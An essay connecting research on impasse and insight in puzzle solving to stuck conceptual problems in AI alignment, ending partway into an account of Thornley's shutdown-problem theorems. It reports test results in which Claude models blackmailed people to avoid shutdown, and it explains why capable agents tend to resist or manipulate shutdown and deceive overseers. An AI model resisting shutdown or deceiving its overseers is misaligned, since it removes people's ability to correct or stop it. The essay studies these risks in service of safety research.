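# What research on impasse and insight implies for stuck alignment problems

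## What does it mean for an alignment problem to be stuck?

AI alignment is the part of AI research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Much of it is engineering, in which researchers train a model, watch how it behaves and correct what they dislike. Some questions cannot be solved this way because nobody can yet say precisely what a solution would look like. These are conceptual alignment problems, which lack the right concepts or formal statement. One is how to build a capable AI that lets people shut it down and does not resist or manipulate them. Another is how to get an AI to report what it knows, even when people cannot check the report. A third, which researchers have since solved, is how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted.

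Psychologists have studied how people get stuck on problems and how they get unstuck for about a century, mostly using puzzles that take minutes. Some alignment researchers now apply their techniques to questions that remain unsolved after years of work. Very little published research connects the two fields, so most of the connection is inference, which has to start with what "stuck" means in each.

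### Impasse and insight

Ross and Vallée-Tourangeau (2022), in *Insight with stumpers*, gave 148 people 80 seconds to solve this riddle: Two Russians stand in a queue. The taller one is the shorter one's brother, but the shorter one is not the taller one's brother. How can that be? The answer, which 24% of them found, is that the shorter Russian is a woman.

Every solver works from a problem representation, a picture of what the elements of the problem are, which moves are allowed and what would count as a solution. Most people presumably picture two men in this riddle, although it gives the sex of only the taller one. If both were men, each would be the other's brother and the riddle would make no sense. A solver may try half-brothers or adoption, then run out of promising moves and not know what to do next, which psychologists call an impasse. Replacing "two men" with "a man and somebody"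 is a representational change, also called restructuring. Insight is reaching a solution by coming to see the problem differently, often suddenly. An insight problem is a puzzle built so that the first reading misleads and another reading makes the solution short.

Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, define impasse more strictly, based on a computer model of puzzle solving. The solver is at an impasse when no available move makes enough progress by its current standard. The standard matters in research because it may itself be mistaken.

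Asking people whether they are stuck is an unreliable way to tell whether they are at an impasse. In *Problem solving stages in the five square problem*, Fedor, Szathmáry and Öllinger (2015) set people a matchstick puzzle online and recorded every move. They counted a solver as being at an impasse when the solver went back over positions already used or stopped moving for an unusually long time. One group also had a button to press whenever they felt stuck, and 42 of the 67 people analysed in that group pressed it at least once. They pressed it no more often during the stretches of repetition and inactivity than while they were actively trying new positions. Some may have walked away from the computer during the inactive periods, and Fedor and colleagues acknowledge that repetition and inactivity may be poor markers of impasse. The recordings also undermine the textbook sequence of search,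 impasse, insight and solution, because 20 of the 39 people who solved the puzzle moved back and forth between searching and impasse.

Ross and Arfini (2024), in *Impasse-driven problem solving*, looked more closely at the feeling of impasse. Many theories treat impasse as a necessary step towards insight, yet people who report an impasse mostly fail. Their four experiments, with 856 participants in total and analyses planned in advance, distinguish impasses that solvers get out of from those they don't. The experiments also break the feeling into three parts: how fast one's thinking seems to go, how pleasant or unpleasant the state is, and how motivated one remains. Resolved and unresolved impasses differed in apparent speed and mood but not in motivation, so giving up inwardly does not seem to distinguish them.

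Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *New psychology research reveals the hidden benefits of hitting a mental wall*, reports the figures for each experiment. In the first, 125 people had a minute to explain why a painting stayed put after mice chewed through its cord (nothing in the riddle says that it was hanging). Of those who felt stuck, 15% solved it, against 32% of the rest. The second experiment gave 247 people 90 seconds with similar riddles and asked whether any impasse had resolved:

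| What the solver reported | Solved correctly | Felt an insight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No impasse | 52% | 45% |
| Impasse, resolved | 53% | 67% |
| Impasse, unresolved | 11% | 7% |

The title of Kara-Yakoubian's article refers to benefits, but these numbers give little evidence of any. People who got stuck and then unstuck did as well as people who never got stuck, but took about 84 seconds compared with 69. The categories also partly restate the outcome, since anyone who has just found an answer has good reason to call the impasse resolved. The middle row deserves more attention, because 47% of the people who felt they had got past the impasse did not have the right answer.

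In the laboratory, all this happens within a couple of minutes. Outside it, an impasse can last for days or years, according to *The irreconcilability of insight*, and the solver need not be concentrating on the problem the whole time.

### Three ways for research to be stuck

Someone solving a riddle is stuck only when they have nothing left to try, which psychologists call an impasse. Alignment researchers use "stuck" for at least three conditions, and someone can work on a stuck alignment problem for years without ever reaching an impasse.

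Having no next idea is the form of being stuck that most resembles the impasse studied in the laboratory. Steven Byrnes, who works on how to align a future AI that learns the way the human brain does, reached this point in 2025 when he tried to think through a world with many competing superhuman AIs. By his own account, he ended up with a lot of notes and a lot of confusion. He dropped the subject, partly because he had come to expect a single dominant AI instead. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents and abstractions, illustrated the same condition in his "postmortem" of the alignment field with an invented researcher called Alice, who sees that she is making no progress on the hard problem and leaves.

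A researcher can also have ideas that all fail for the same reason. Byrnes has had two general plans since at least 2022. One is to instill desires that people approve of in an AI during training, and hope that they survive as it keeps learning. The other is to figure out how human social instincts such as compassion work in the brain, and build something like them into the AI's reward function, which scores how well things are going and so shapes what the AI comes to want. At the end of 2025, he thought both plans had severe, possibly fatal problems, and he had no better plan.

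Byrnes's worries about the two plans may share a cause. Planted desires may not hold once the AI forms new concepts and meets new options. Human instincts may work well only in a creature that thinks at human speed, lives among humans and cannot overpower them. Both worries concern conditions that hold early on but would no longer hold for a much more capable AI. Byrnes had also noticed during the year that the plans were two points on one spectrum, and he disliked the whole spectrum. The common cause is an inference from his list. If it is correct, he is better placed than someone with no ideas, because a shared reason for failure gives him something definite to question.

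Byrnes still learned things that year and kept a list of them. He compared the year to wading through waist-deep mud, and at the end he found that he was still in the mud but in a different part of it. His work on neuroscience the year before had gone much faster. He attributes the difference to the many existing neuroscience experiments and to the fact that each open question was surrounded by things he believed he understood, which he didn't have in alignment.

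Wentworth's other invented researcher, Bob, is in the third condition, producing results that do not bear on the problem. He does not feel stuck, repeat himself or stop working, so neither Fedor's recordings nor Ross and Arfini's questionnaire would identify him as stuck. In Ormerod and Ross's terms, he has plenty of moves that make progress by his current standard, but the standard is wrong. If people like Alice leave and people like Bob stay, the field can grow and publish more every year without making progress on its central problem.

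Wentworth's parable doesn't show how many researchers are like Bob, and it assumes that somebody can recognise one. In a review of technical AI safety work in 2025, Arb Research estimated that roughly 500 or more people work on what it calls iterative alignment, which means nudging a model's outputs in the desired direction through further training. Most large AI companies do this. Arb lists the assumptions needed for it to be enough, including that AI progress stays fairly smooth, that models learn broadly human concepts, and that a model will not easily manage to deceive people at the first attempt. Researchers in agent foundations, the area to which many conceptual problems belong, instead try to define notions such as agency and optimisation precisely in mathematical terms before relying on them. Many of the 500 are in Bob's position if the assumptions Arb lists fail, but if they hold,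 those 500 people are solving alignment and the theorists are working on questions that nobody needs answered.

### Is alignment stuck at all?

Some researchers have concluded that alignment is not stuck. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks developers can fail repeatedly and learn from it, whereas the older fear was that they would have to get alignment right the first time. His reason is that new models cost too much and improve too gradually for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage over everybody else. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes that alignment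 research makes no further progress.

In early 2026 Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic and is often grouped with the optimists, saw both progress and an unsolved problem. His *Alignment is not solved* reports that fairly simple additions to training had reduced one family of misbehaviour in Anthropic's Claude models, which includes blackmailing people to avoid shutdown, to essentially zero in tests. He describes this as alignment "on easy mode", because people could still read and understand what the models of that time produced. He calls the problem unsolved for AI whose actions people cannot follow. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with him that the problem of overseeing systems much smarter than humans still lay ahead. Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science, had a different worry: he thought safe AI possible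 but did not expect companies to build it without regulation.

Leike proposes an indirect approach to the unsolved part. He writes that the aim should be an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and that people can trust to do it, which would then work out how to align its successors. This is a representational change, since it alters what counts as a solution. It is less clear whether it avoids the conceptual problems or just leaves them to the AI. A commenter on Leike's post objects that copies of one model would share their errors of judgement, whereas human science relies on different people making different mistakes and catching each other's. Leike's team had also got stuck. It spent a good part of 2025 on tasks that have no clear way to grade an answer, made little progress, and did not really know why. He thinks that automated research can go a long way without such tasks,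 because researchers have found ways to measure progress in many areas of alignment. Conceptual problems are among the most likely exceptions, since it is hard to score work on a problem that nobody has managed to state.

Byrnes rejects the optimists' evidence on other grounds. He guesses that the methods behind today's language models will level off before they produce an AI able to run the world by itself, and that a more brain-like kind of AI will reach that level instead, so good behaviour in current models reassures him very little. He conceded at the end of 2025 that no levelling off had happened yet and that his guess was far from certain. Someone who expects language models to reach that level has much less reason to share his pessimism, so much of this disagreement is about which kind of AI needs aligning.

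Others think that the field has barely stated its questions. A commenter on *Why solving alignment is likely a category mistake* complains that even the safety-minded companies treat alignment purely as a machine learning problem and ignore its philosophical side, and thinks there is a 70% chance that this is a mistake. The post itself goes further and compares "solving alignment" to writing a paper that contains the solution to geopolitical stability. That seems right about alignment as a whole, which may never be finished the way a puzzle is, but it fits the individual problems less well. The question of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements also looked vague for years, and it turned out to have an exact statement and an answer.

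## Why do people get stuck, and when should they stop searching and rethink the problem?

Psychologists have three main explanations for why people get stuck on insight problems, and much of the debate over these explanations has been about the nine-dot puzzle. The puzzle shows three rows of three dots in a square. The solver has to join all nine dots with four straight lines, without lifting the pen or retracing a line. Typically, less than 5% of people solve it within ten minutes, according to *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution* (Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues, 2022).

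In one solution, the first line starts at the top left dot and runs along the top row to a point one step past the last dot. The second runs diagonally back through the middle dot of the right-hand column and the middle dot of the bottom row, to a point one step below the left-hand column. The third goes straight up that column to the top left dot, and the fourth runs diagonally from there through the centre to the bottom right.

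The popular explanation, that people see a square and do not think of leaving it, is at best part of the answer. It may be where the phrase "think outside the box" comes from.

### Three explanations

Representational change theory, developed by Stellan Ohlsson and Günther Knoblich, is the closest to the popular explanation. The look and wording of a problem bring past experience to mind, which determines what the solver treats as fixed or changeable. The solver then searches the remaining possibilities. If none of them is a solution, repeated failure leads to an impasse and triggers a change of representation. The solver may drop an assumption (constraint relaxation), break up a familiar unit (chunk decomposition) or describe the elements in new terms (re-encoding), and then searches again. In the nine-dot puzzle, for example, the solver has to drop the assumption that the lines must stay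 inside the square. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2006), in *Heuristics and representational change in two-move matchstick arithmetic tasks*, describe the change as unconscious rather than deliberate.

Ormerod and Ross have two objections to this. First, someone who drops a rule of arithmetic to find an answer still needs arithmetic to check it, so the same knowledge has to be switched off and on at once. Second, dropping a wrong assumption does not tell the solver where to look next, because the ideas that might replace it are practically endless. Ohlsson revised the theory in 2011 to specify how failure changes which pieces of knowledge are active. The revision helps explain how a solver drops an assumption, but whether it explains what replaces that assumption is less clear.

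James MacGregor, Thomas Ormerod and Edward Chronicle proposed in 2001 that people get stuck because of how they choose their moves. According to Kershaw and Ohlsson's summary of this progress monitoring theory in *Training for Insight*, people working on the nine-dot problem always draw the line that cancels the most dots. They look between one and four lines ahead and judge whether a line is good enough by comparing it with the number of dots and lines they have left. They consider going outside the figure only when every line they can foresee makes too little progress, and even then only with some probability.

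The standard for "enough" is the number of dots left divided by the number of lines left. Someone who goes round the edge of the square does well by it for a long time:

| Line | Dots needed | Dots cancelled, staying inside | Dots cancelled, correct solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 ÷ 3 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 | 1 | 2 |

The centre dot is left over. Up to the last line, the hopeless attempt and the correct one score exactly the same, so a solver who cannot see four lines ahead has no reason to suspect the hopeless one. (The computer model of Ormerod, Rusconi and colleagues, in *Modelling insight*, requires a line to cancel more dots than the standard, which would already rule out the second line. The 2022 paper only requires a line to meet it, and that version fits the theory's claim that failure comes late.)

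If people get stuck because failure comes late, making it come earlier should help. Ormerod and colleagues tested this with a version of the nine-dot puzzle that allows only three lines, so each line must cancel three dots. The first line can do so, but a second line inside the square cancels only two more, and the attempt fails almost at once. In their test, 24 of 69 people solved this version, compared with 9 of 67 for the usual one. This result is hard to explain with representational change theory, because the three-line solution also needs turns outside the square, and at very sharp angles. Ormerod and colleagues concede that the three-line limit may have helped for another reason, by making people think of three rows of dots rather than a square. However, most attempts at both versions still stayed inside the dots, which counts against that explanation.

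A second result supports this. According to Ormerod and colleagues, people who are given the first line do better when it stays inside the square than when it extends beyond it. Although the line that goes outside gives away the supposed secret, the line inside makes solvers run out of good moves sooner. Ormerod, Chronicle and MacGregor found that fewer people solved another puzzle when the starting position offered promising-looking moves, and that people were then more likely to miss visual hints about the right first move.

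The 2001 theory explained little about where new ideas come from once the solver has run out of moves. In its successor, a 2024 computer model called PRODIGI, they come from the failed attempts. Suppose a solver has made two attempts that each cancel five dots with two lines, one with a right angle between the lines and the other with an angle of 45 degrees. Comparing them shows that the solver can vary both angle and length, since the diagonal line is longer. The solver can then vary both on purpose, but may still never find the right lines. Ormerod and Ross point out that earlier computer models of insight started with the relevant knowledge and only had to determine when to use it, whereas PRODIGI has to discover it.

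Robert Weisberg argues that people solve insight problems with the same search, reasoning and past experience that they use on any other problem. On his view, the nine-dot puzzle is hard because hardly anybody has experience of joining dots the way it requires. If he is right, an insight is ordinary problem solving in which the last step happens to come quickly.

### What happens when people are told to leave the square

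Weisberg and Alba published a simple test of the popular explanation in 1981. They told people that they could draw lines outside the square. Kershaw and Ohlsson report that this helped only when combined with hints that gave away part of the solution, such as the starting dot or the first line. Lateral Action, a blog on creativity, cites Weisberg's later book on two experiments of this kind, in which only 20–25% of people solved the puzzle although everyone drew outside the square. Those who solved it took a long time and tried many different drawings.

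That is much better than 5%, so the assumption does seem to hold people back. But most people who dropped it were still stuck. Remembering the trick is not enough either. In an earlier study that Ormerod and colleagues describe, 40 people said they had solved the puzzle before, but 16 of them could not solve it again in two 30-second attempts, even though 13 of those 16 drew lines outside the square.

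In *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich argue that finding the right representation is often not enough because it gives the solver far more to search than the wrong one did. Only a limited number of lines can be drawn inside the square, but a line that leaves it can end anywhere. They gave 136 people ten minutes with the puzzle, some with no help and others with small arrows inside the dots that showed the direction of a solution. Among people who drew at least one line outside the square, half of those without help went on to solve the puzzle, compared with more than 90% of those with arrows. Very few unaided people drew a line outside, so the 50% is a rough figure, but the difference is large. The researchers conclude that this puzzle requires a change of representation, that the change is often not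 sufficient, and that guidance matters even more after it than before.

The arrows alone did not get significantly more people to go outside the square. Adding two dots to mark where the lines should turn did, and 28 of 33 people then went outside. The other five stayed inside even though the page showed both the route and the turning points.

Kershaw and Ohlsson first suspected that people struggle with the nine-dot puzzle because they are willing to leave the square but reluctant to turn where there is no dot. Training on such turns raised the success rate on a related puzzle from 37% to 63%, but it helped much less with the nine-dot puzzle itself. *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, by Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne, therefore argues that people face several obstacles at once. The dots look like a closed figure (perception), people are used to children's puzzles in which every line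 ends on a dot (knowledge), and there are many possible sequences of lines to keep track of (processing). Kershaw and Ohlsson developed the same argument in a 2004 article.

If they are right, removing one obstacle should help only slightly, and it did. After practice with turns in empty space, 12 of 80 people solved the puzzle, compared with 1 of 80 who had practised turning on dots. After learning to recognise or trace the shape of the solution, 7 of 60 solved it, compared with 1 of 60 who had learned an irrelevant shape. A third experiment combined both kinds of practice with feedback, and the experimenters told people that the solution would have the shape they had learned and that they would have to draw outside the dots and turn in empty space. Only 40% solved it, although everyone had been told nearly everything about the solution except where to put it. Twelve of the 30 never drew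 a line outside the dots.

A technique for getting unstuck can remove a real obstacle and still appear to fail. A researcher may use it to find and drop a wrong assumption, see no improvement because two other obstacles remain, and then put the assumption back.

Experiments comparing the first two theories have not settled which is right. Two of them used matchstick arithmetic, in which people correct a false sum by moving matchsticks. Öllinger and colleagues found, with 120 people, that success depended heavily on how much the representation had to change and hardly at all on whether a move seemed to bring the two sides of the sum closer together. Ormerod and MacGregor (2020), in *The complementary roles of knowledge and strategy in insight problem-solving*, found that both mattered. On the hardest kind of sum, 4 of 32 people succeeded when all the numbers were small, and 21 of 34 succeeded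 when one number was so large that it was the obvious thing to change, which was also the right thing to change. Past experience probably determines where the obstacles are, while the sense of progress determines whether the solver moves towards or away from them.

### Is representational change a single process?

If rethinking a problem is a general ability, people who are good at it in puzzles should be good at it elsewhere. Dygert and Jarosz (2026), in *Navigating the Garden Path*, looked for this ability in reading. A garden-path sentence leads the reader into a wrong interpretation and then rules it out. One of theirs, slightly shortened, is "While the artist drew the child gobbled up his ice cream." Most readers presumably think the artist drew the child, and have to go back when they reach "gobbled".

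In the first experiment, 85 students read such sentences mixed with ordinary ones and judged statements about them. They also solved anagrams and puzzles that hide a phrase in the layout of words. Students who understood more of the garden-path sentences solved more puzzles, even after Dygert and Jarosz controlled for comprehension of the ordinary sentences. The correlation was 0.33, so the two abilities shared about 11% of their variation.

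The second experiment, with 97 students, added tests of working memory and of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar material. Skill with ambiguous sentences explained 9% of the variation in anagram scores beyond what working memory explained, and 5% beyond what fluid intelligence explained. It explained almost nothing extra for arithmetic problems that follow a fixed procedure. This counts a little against Weisberg, because if insight were only ordinary reasoning, we would expect the reasoning test to account for the whole link between ambiguous sentences and anagrams.

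It counts only a little, because Dygert and Jarosz did not measure restructuring directly but inferred it from the pattern of scores. The garden-path test was also not very reliable. Once the analysis included fluid intelligence, the garden-path sentences alone no longer clearly predicted anagram scores. The 5% comes from pooling them with a second kind of ambiguous sentence, which can be read in two equally correct ways. When the question required students to notice that ambiguity, their scores also predicted their arithmetic scores, contrary to the theory.

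The term "restructuring" may also cover several processes. *The modulating role of sources of difficulty in interactive matchstick algebra* distinguishes deliberate restructuring through analysis from unconscious restructuring, and changes that start from a problem's physical layout from changes that start from reasoning about the problem. The same people may tend to be good at several of these. Nothing in the two experiments suggests that practice with one would improve another, let alone that practice with anagrams would help with a research problem.

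### When does it pay to rethink?

These theories describe what makes people rethink a problem. Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, asks when they ought to, and treats it as a decision about where to spend effort. A solver can keep searching with the concepts and methods already available, or can spend effort on finding a new one. Each step of the search has a return:

return = progress towards the goal ÷ cost of the step

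The cost may be time, the number of operations or the load on memory. A lasting fall in the return is what Aenugu calls a bottleneck. People experience it as tedium when long calculations achieve little, or as frustration when attempts keep failing. They may also find no solution within the number of steps they are able to plan. A bottleneck does not supply the new idea. It is only evidence that carrying on is poor value, and switching is worthwhile when

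E[C_discover(r) + C⋆(X; R ∪ {r})] < E[C_solve | X, R]

X is the problem, R is everything the solver can already use, r is a new concept or method, and E is the expected value, the average over possible outcomes. The left side is the effort of discovering r plus the least effort needed to solve the problem once r is available. The right side is the remaining effort needed to solve it without r. Suppose a mathematician expects to need another 100 days with existing methods, and thinks that a better notation would take 30 days to invent and leave 40 days of work. The total of 70 is less than 100, so the notation is worth inventing. If it would take 80 days to invent, the total would be 120, and the notation would be worth inventing only if it also saved enough time on other problems, which Aenugu counts as a further benefit. Neither side includes the years already spent on the problem, which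 matter only as evidence of how much effort is still needed.

Aenugu illustrates the account with eight cases from the history of mathematics. In one, mathematicians had found formulas for the solutions of equations up to the fourth degree but repeatedly failed to find one for the fifth. They made progress when they stopped looking for the solutions themselves and studied the ways of swapping them around, which led to group theory. No general formula of the kind they wanted exists, so continuing as before could never have worked, and almost any amount of effort on a new approach was worthwhile. But Aenugu picked all eight cases with hindsight, and all are successes. They leave out people who abandoned a good method too early or spent years on a new formalism that solved nothing. Aenugu also acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that boredom causes people to restructure a problem, and deliberately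 leaves open how people find new concepts.

The inequality is hard to dispute in principle, but the solver has to estimate both sides, and the nine-dot puzzle shows how badly that can go. No solution exists inside the square, so the right-hand side is infinite and the solver should look outside the square from the start. But the solver judges by progress so far, and three successive lines inside the square make as much progress as the correct ones would have. The left-hand side is no easier to estimate, since it is the effort needed to discover something the solver has not thought of yet.

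Researchers working on conceptual alignment problems cannot measure progress the way someone solving the puzzle can by counting dots, because there is no agreed statement of the solution. Aenugu does not discuss such problems, so what follows is inference. Without that measure, a researcher cannot tell a slow but sound approach from a hopeless one. Frustration does not help much, because it depends on having expected a certain amount of progress.

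Researchers may instead use a substitute measure, such as the number of theorems proved or papers published. By that measure, Wentworth's fictional researcher Bob gets an excellent return and has no reason to rethink the problem.

The three-line version of the puzzle suggests trying to make bad approaches fail sooner. In research, this could mean starting with the last step of a plan. For example, before spending a year on how to instill good desires in an AI, a researcher could ask what would have to be true for those desires to survive once the AI is far more capable, and whether anything could make it true. The answer may be wrong, but reaching it doesn't require a way to measure progress on the earlier steps.

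Time spent is also easier to observe than progress, so a researcher can decide in advance how many months to work with one way of describing a problem before trying another. Any such limit is partly arbitrary, and some sound approaches will need longer.

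## Does dropping an assumption break an impasse?

The classic test of constraint relaxation, or dropping a false assumption, is matchstick arithmetic. The solver sees a false sum in Roman numerals made of matchsticks and has to make it true by moving one stick. For example:

IV = III − I

Most people presumably try to change one of the numbers. The solution leaves all three alone. The solver takes one stick from the equals sign, which turns it into a minus sign, and adds that stick to the minus sign, which becomes an equals sign:

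IV − III = I

### The matchstick experiments

Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues (1999), in *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving*, argued that these puzzles are hard because people apply the rules of school arithmetic to them. They identified three such rules. A number cannot change unless something else changes to compensate (the value constraint). Plus, minus and equals signs stay as they are (the operator constraint). An equation expresses a calculation, so a statement like III = III = III is pointless (the tautology constraint). They predicted that people would drop the value constraint most easily and the tautology constraint least easily, because changing a number affects only one part of the solver's picture of the problem, while changing the form of the equation affects all of it.

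Familiar symbols are a separate obstacle. Knoblich and colleagues call VII a loose chunk because its parts, V and I, have meanings of their own, and X a tight chunk because its two slanted sticks do not. Plus and equals signs are in between. Tight chunks should be harder to break up than loose ones.

In the first experiment, 20 students in Hamburg had up to five minutes for each of six problems, and then got six new problems of the same types:

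| Type | Example | Solution | What has to change | Median time, first set | Median time, second set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | VI = VII + I | VII = VI + I | Numbers | 40 s | 33 s |
| B | I = II + II | I = III − II | A sign, usually with a number | 155 s | 38 s |
| C | III = III + III | III = III = III | A sign and the form of the equation | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |
| D | XI = III + III | VI = III + III | A number, by splitting the X | 140 s | 42 s |

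At every one-minute mark, students had solved more problems of type A than of type B, and more of type B than of type C, as predicted. Type D was also harder than type A. In the second set these differences disappeared, and students took about ten seconds to solve the type that at least half of them had failed to solve in the first set.

They might simply have recognised problems that looked alike. To check this, Knoblich and colleagues gave 78 students in Chicago a second set of problems that either repeated the first exactly or changed the numerals, their order, or both. The success rate rose from 67% to 96% when the problems were identical, and from 71% to 95% when both numerals and order were new. Resemblance mattered little, although it saved a few seconds on type C.

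Another experiment, with 34 students, helped people with only one of the two obstacles. One group began with equations such as VI = III = III, which show that an equation may have two equals signs. These students later took a median of 11 seconds on ordinary type C problems, compared with 175 seconds for students without this preparation. The preparation gave no such advantage with splitting an X. 69% of the prepared students managed this at their first attempt, compared with 61% of the others, a difference well within chance.

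Eye movements also fit this account. In a later experiment, 24 students looked longer at the numbers than at the signs when they started on a problem. On III = III + III, the nine who found the answer shifted their attention to the signs in the last third of their attempt, and the 15 who failed did not. This does not prove that the shift in attention came before the right idea, because people who have just had the idea will look at the symbols it involves. But Bilalic et al. (2019), in *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving*, found that attention to the crucial elements often rose gradually before the solution, and that the earlier it rose, the less sudden the solution felt. People may begin to doubt an assumption some time before they notice they have dropped it.

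### What carries over to the next problem

Knoblich and colleagues told students the answer whenever they ran out of time. Much of the improvement on the hardest problem types may therefore come from being shown which assumption was false rather than finding it. Nasvytis and Fan (2026), in *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, did not reveal the answers. They asked 189 people to think aloud while working on five matchstick problems, with four minutes for each. One group's problems all needed the same kind of change, while the other group's each needed a different kind.

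When the kind of change stayed the same, the estimated success rate rose from 32% on the first problem to 75% on the fifth. When it varied, the rate never went above 39%. After their first success, people who kept getting the same kind of change solved 84% of the remaining problems, while those who got varied kinds solved 44%. That comparison somewhat overstates the first group's advantage, because people who happened to get an easy kind of problem were likely to succeed early and then had more easy ones to come. The rise from 32% to 75% doesn't have this flaw because it includes everybody.

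The recordings suggest that people had learned to narrow their search. In both groups, they considered about two fewer possible moves on the first problem they solved than on the ones they had failed before it. Only those who kept getting the same kind of problem narrowed their search further afterwards, and only they began to remark that a problem was of a familiar kind, though such remarks made up only about 2% of what they said.

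So people who had dropped an assumption kept it dropped, but they did not become noticeably better at dropping others. Five puzzles are not much practice, and longer training might work better. None of these experiments tested constraint relaxation as a deliberate technique, and Knoblich and colleagues do not claim that people can do it at will.

### When nobody knows which assumption is false

The psychologists built each puzzle around an assumption they knew to be false. The solver doesn't know which assumption that is, and may not notice making one. A solver given a list of the three arithmetical constraints can easily solve even III = III + III. Moving a stick from one number to another would produce IIII, which is not a proper numeral. Turning the plus sign into a minus sign leaves a spare stick that none of the numbers can take. But if the solver drops the assumption that an equation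 has only one equals sign, the spare stick can turn the minus sign into a second one, giving III = III = III.

A researcher has to list the assumptions first, and may leave out the one that matters because it seems like a plain fact. Some of the listed assumptions will also turn out to be real requirements. For example, it is easy to design an AI that never resists being switched off if it doesn't have to do anything useful, but that doesn't solve the original problem, which is to design a useful AI that doesn't resist.

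The matchstick experiments offer no method for making such a list, so any method has to come from experience or inference. One possibility is to compare the failed attempts with the problem statement and list, as candidates, anything that all the attempts share but the statement does not require. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, posting as tsvibt, recommends something similar in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). When a proposal fails, he suggests drawing a sweeping conclusion of the form "no alignment proposal can work unless it does X", then trying to refute it. He also tells newcomers to invent complete proposals and break them, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He bases this advice on about a decade of work on the problem and says he gives no evidence for it.

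Researchers could also take apart the concepts in the problem statement, as a solver takes apart the X. A technical term that they use as a single unit may contain several assumptions, and they may need only some of them.

It is less obvious where on the list to start. People seem to drop narrow assumptions before wide ones, which makes sense as a first pass because less has to be rebuilt afterwards. But people who have worked on a problem for years have probably already tried dropping the narrow ones, so the wide ones are better candidates than they were at the start. Benson-Tilsen argues for examining key assumptions early and often, because a researcher who holds a wrong one misses everything that would follow from dropping it. A compromise is to spend just long enough on each wide assumption to see what becomes possible without it, before deciding which one deserves months of work.

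### The shutdown problem

Research on how to build an AI that lets people switch it off gives an unusually clear example of such a list. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the problem in 2015. According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, they wanted an agent, meaning an AI that acts in pursuit of goals, with four properties:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
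- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

The difficulty is that an agent can usually achieve more of almost any goal by staying switched on or, as Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

One obvious solution is to train the agent to want whatever people want, and another is to train it to dislike resisting shutdown. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Elliott Thornley (2025) thinks both are worth trying but doesn't want to rely on them. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, and even if they reward the right behaviour, the agent may learn the wrong lesson. Nobody can yet check what it has learned. It may also start to work against its developers during training. "Resisting shutdown"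 is also a complicated idea, because it includes staying on by manipulating the user but not staying on by doing good work.

In 2015 Stuart Armstrong proposed a more technical solution, which adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function, the function that assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it. The term would adjust so that the agent always valued being switched off exactly as much as carrying on. Soares and colleagues found several ways such an agent could still fail to be shutdownable. One weakness is that an agent that does not care whether anyone presses the shutdown button has no reason of its own to repair the button if it breaks.

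### Three theorems and a list of conditions

In an earlier paper, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proved three theorems about why the problem is hard. He narrowed it to designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Under the first theorem's six conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will reliably try to stop anyone from pressing it, and one that prefers to be shut down will try to get it pressed. To be safe, the agent must have no preference either way.

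The second theorem implies that the agent will rarely be indifferent about when it stops. The theorem's main condition is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose the agent's job is to discover facts, and it finds between zero and five of them in either a short run or a long one. For a given running time, it prefers more facts to fewer, as it must to be useful. If it is exactly indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a long run to three in a short one. A short run can be paired with a long one in 36 ways, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it stops, and so a motive to interfere with the shutdown button.

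The third theorem shows that an agent with some patience can be willing to interfere with its shutdown button even when interfering takes effort. A patient agent sometimes accepts less now for more later. Suppose an agent is indifferent between finding five facts and then being shut down, and finding five facts and then three more. Suppose it also prefers four facts followed by five to five facts followed by three. Then it prefers four facts followed by five to five facts followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact now to avoid the button later. More patient agents will give up more, and patience is part of what makes an agent useful.

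Thornley did not intend the theorems as a proof that the problem is hopeless. An agent that reliably leaves the button alone must violate at least one of the conditions. He therefore went through them, asking whether a useful agent could do without each one and whether that would help:

| Condition | Could a useful agent do without it? | Would that help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent thinks at least one step ahead | Hardly | |
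| It prefers a better chance of the outcome it prefers | Hardly | |
| If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| Shifting probability between equally good outcomes makes no difference to it | Perhaps | Hard to see how |
| It doesn't mind, for its own sake, whether it has tried to manipulate the button | Perhaps | Only if training made the aversion strong and general enough, and nobody could be confident of that |
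| Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | Perhaps, as in Armstrong's proposal | Partly |
| It has some patience | Hardly | |
| Its preferences are complete | Left for later work | Left for later work |

On a first look, no condition got a clear "yes" to both questions. Thornley chose to pursue completeness.

### Preferences that leave some pairs unranked

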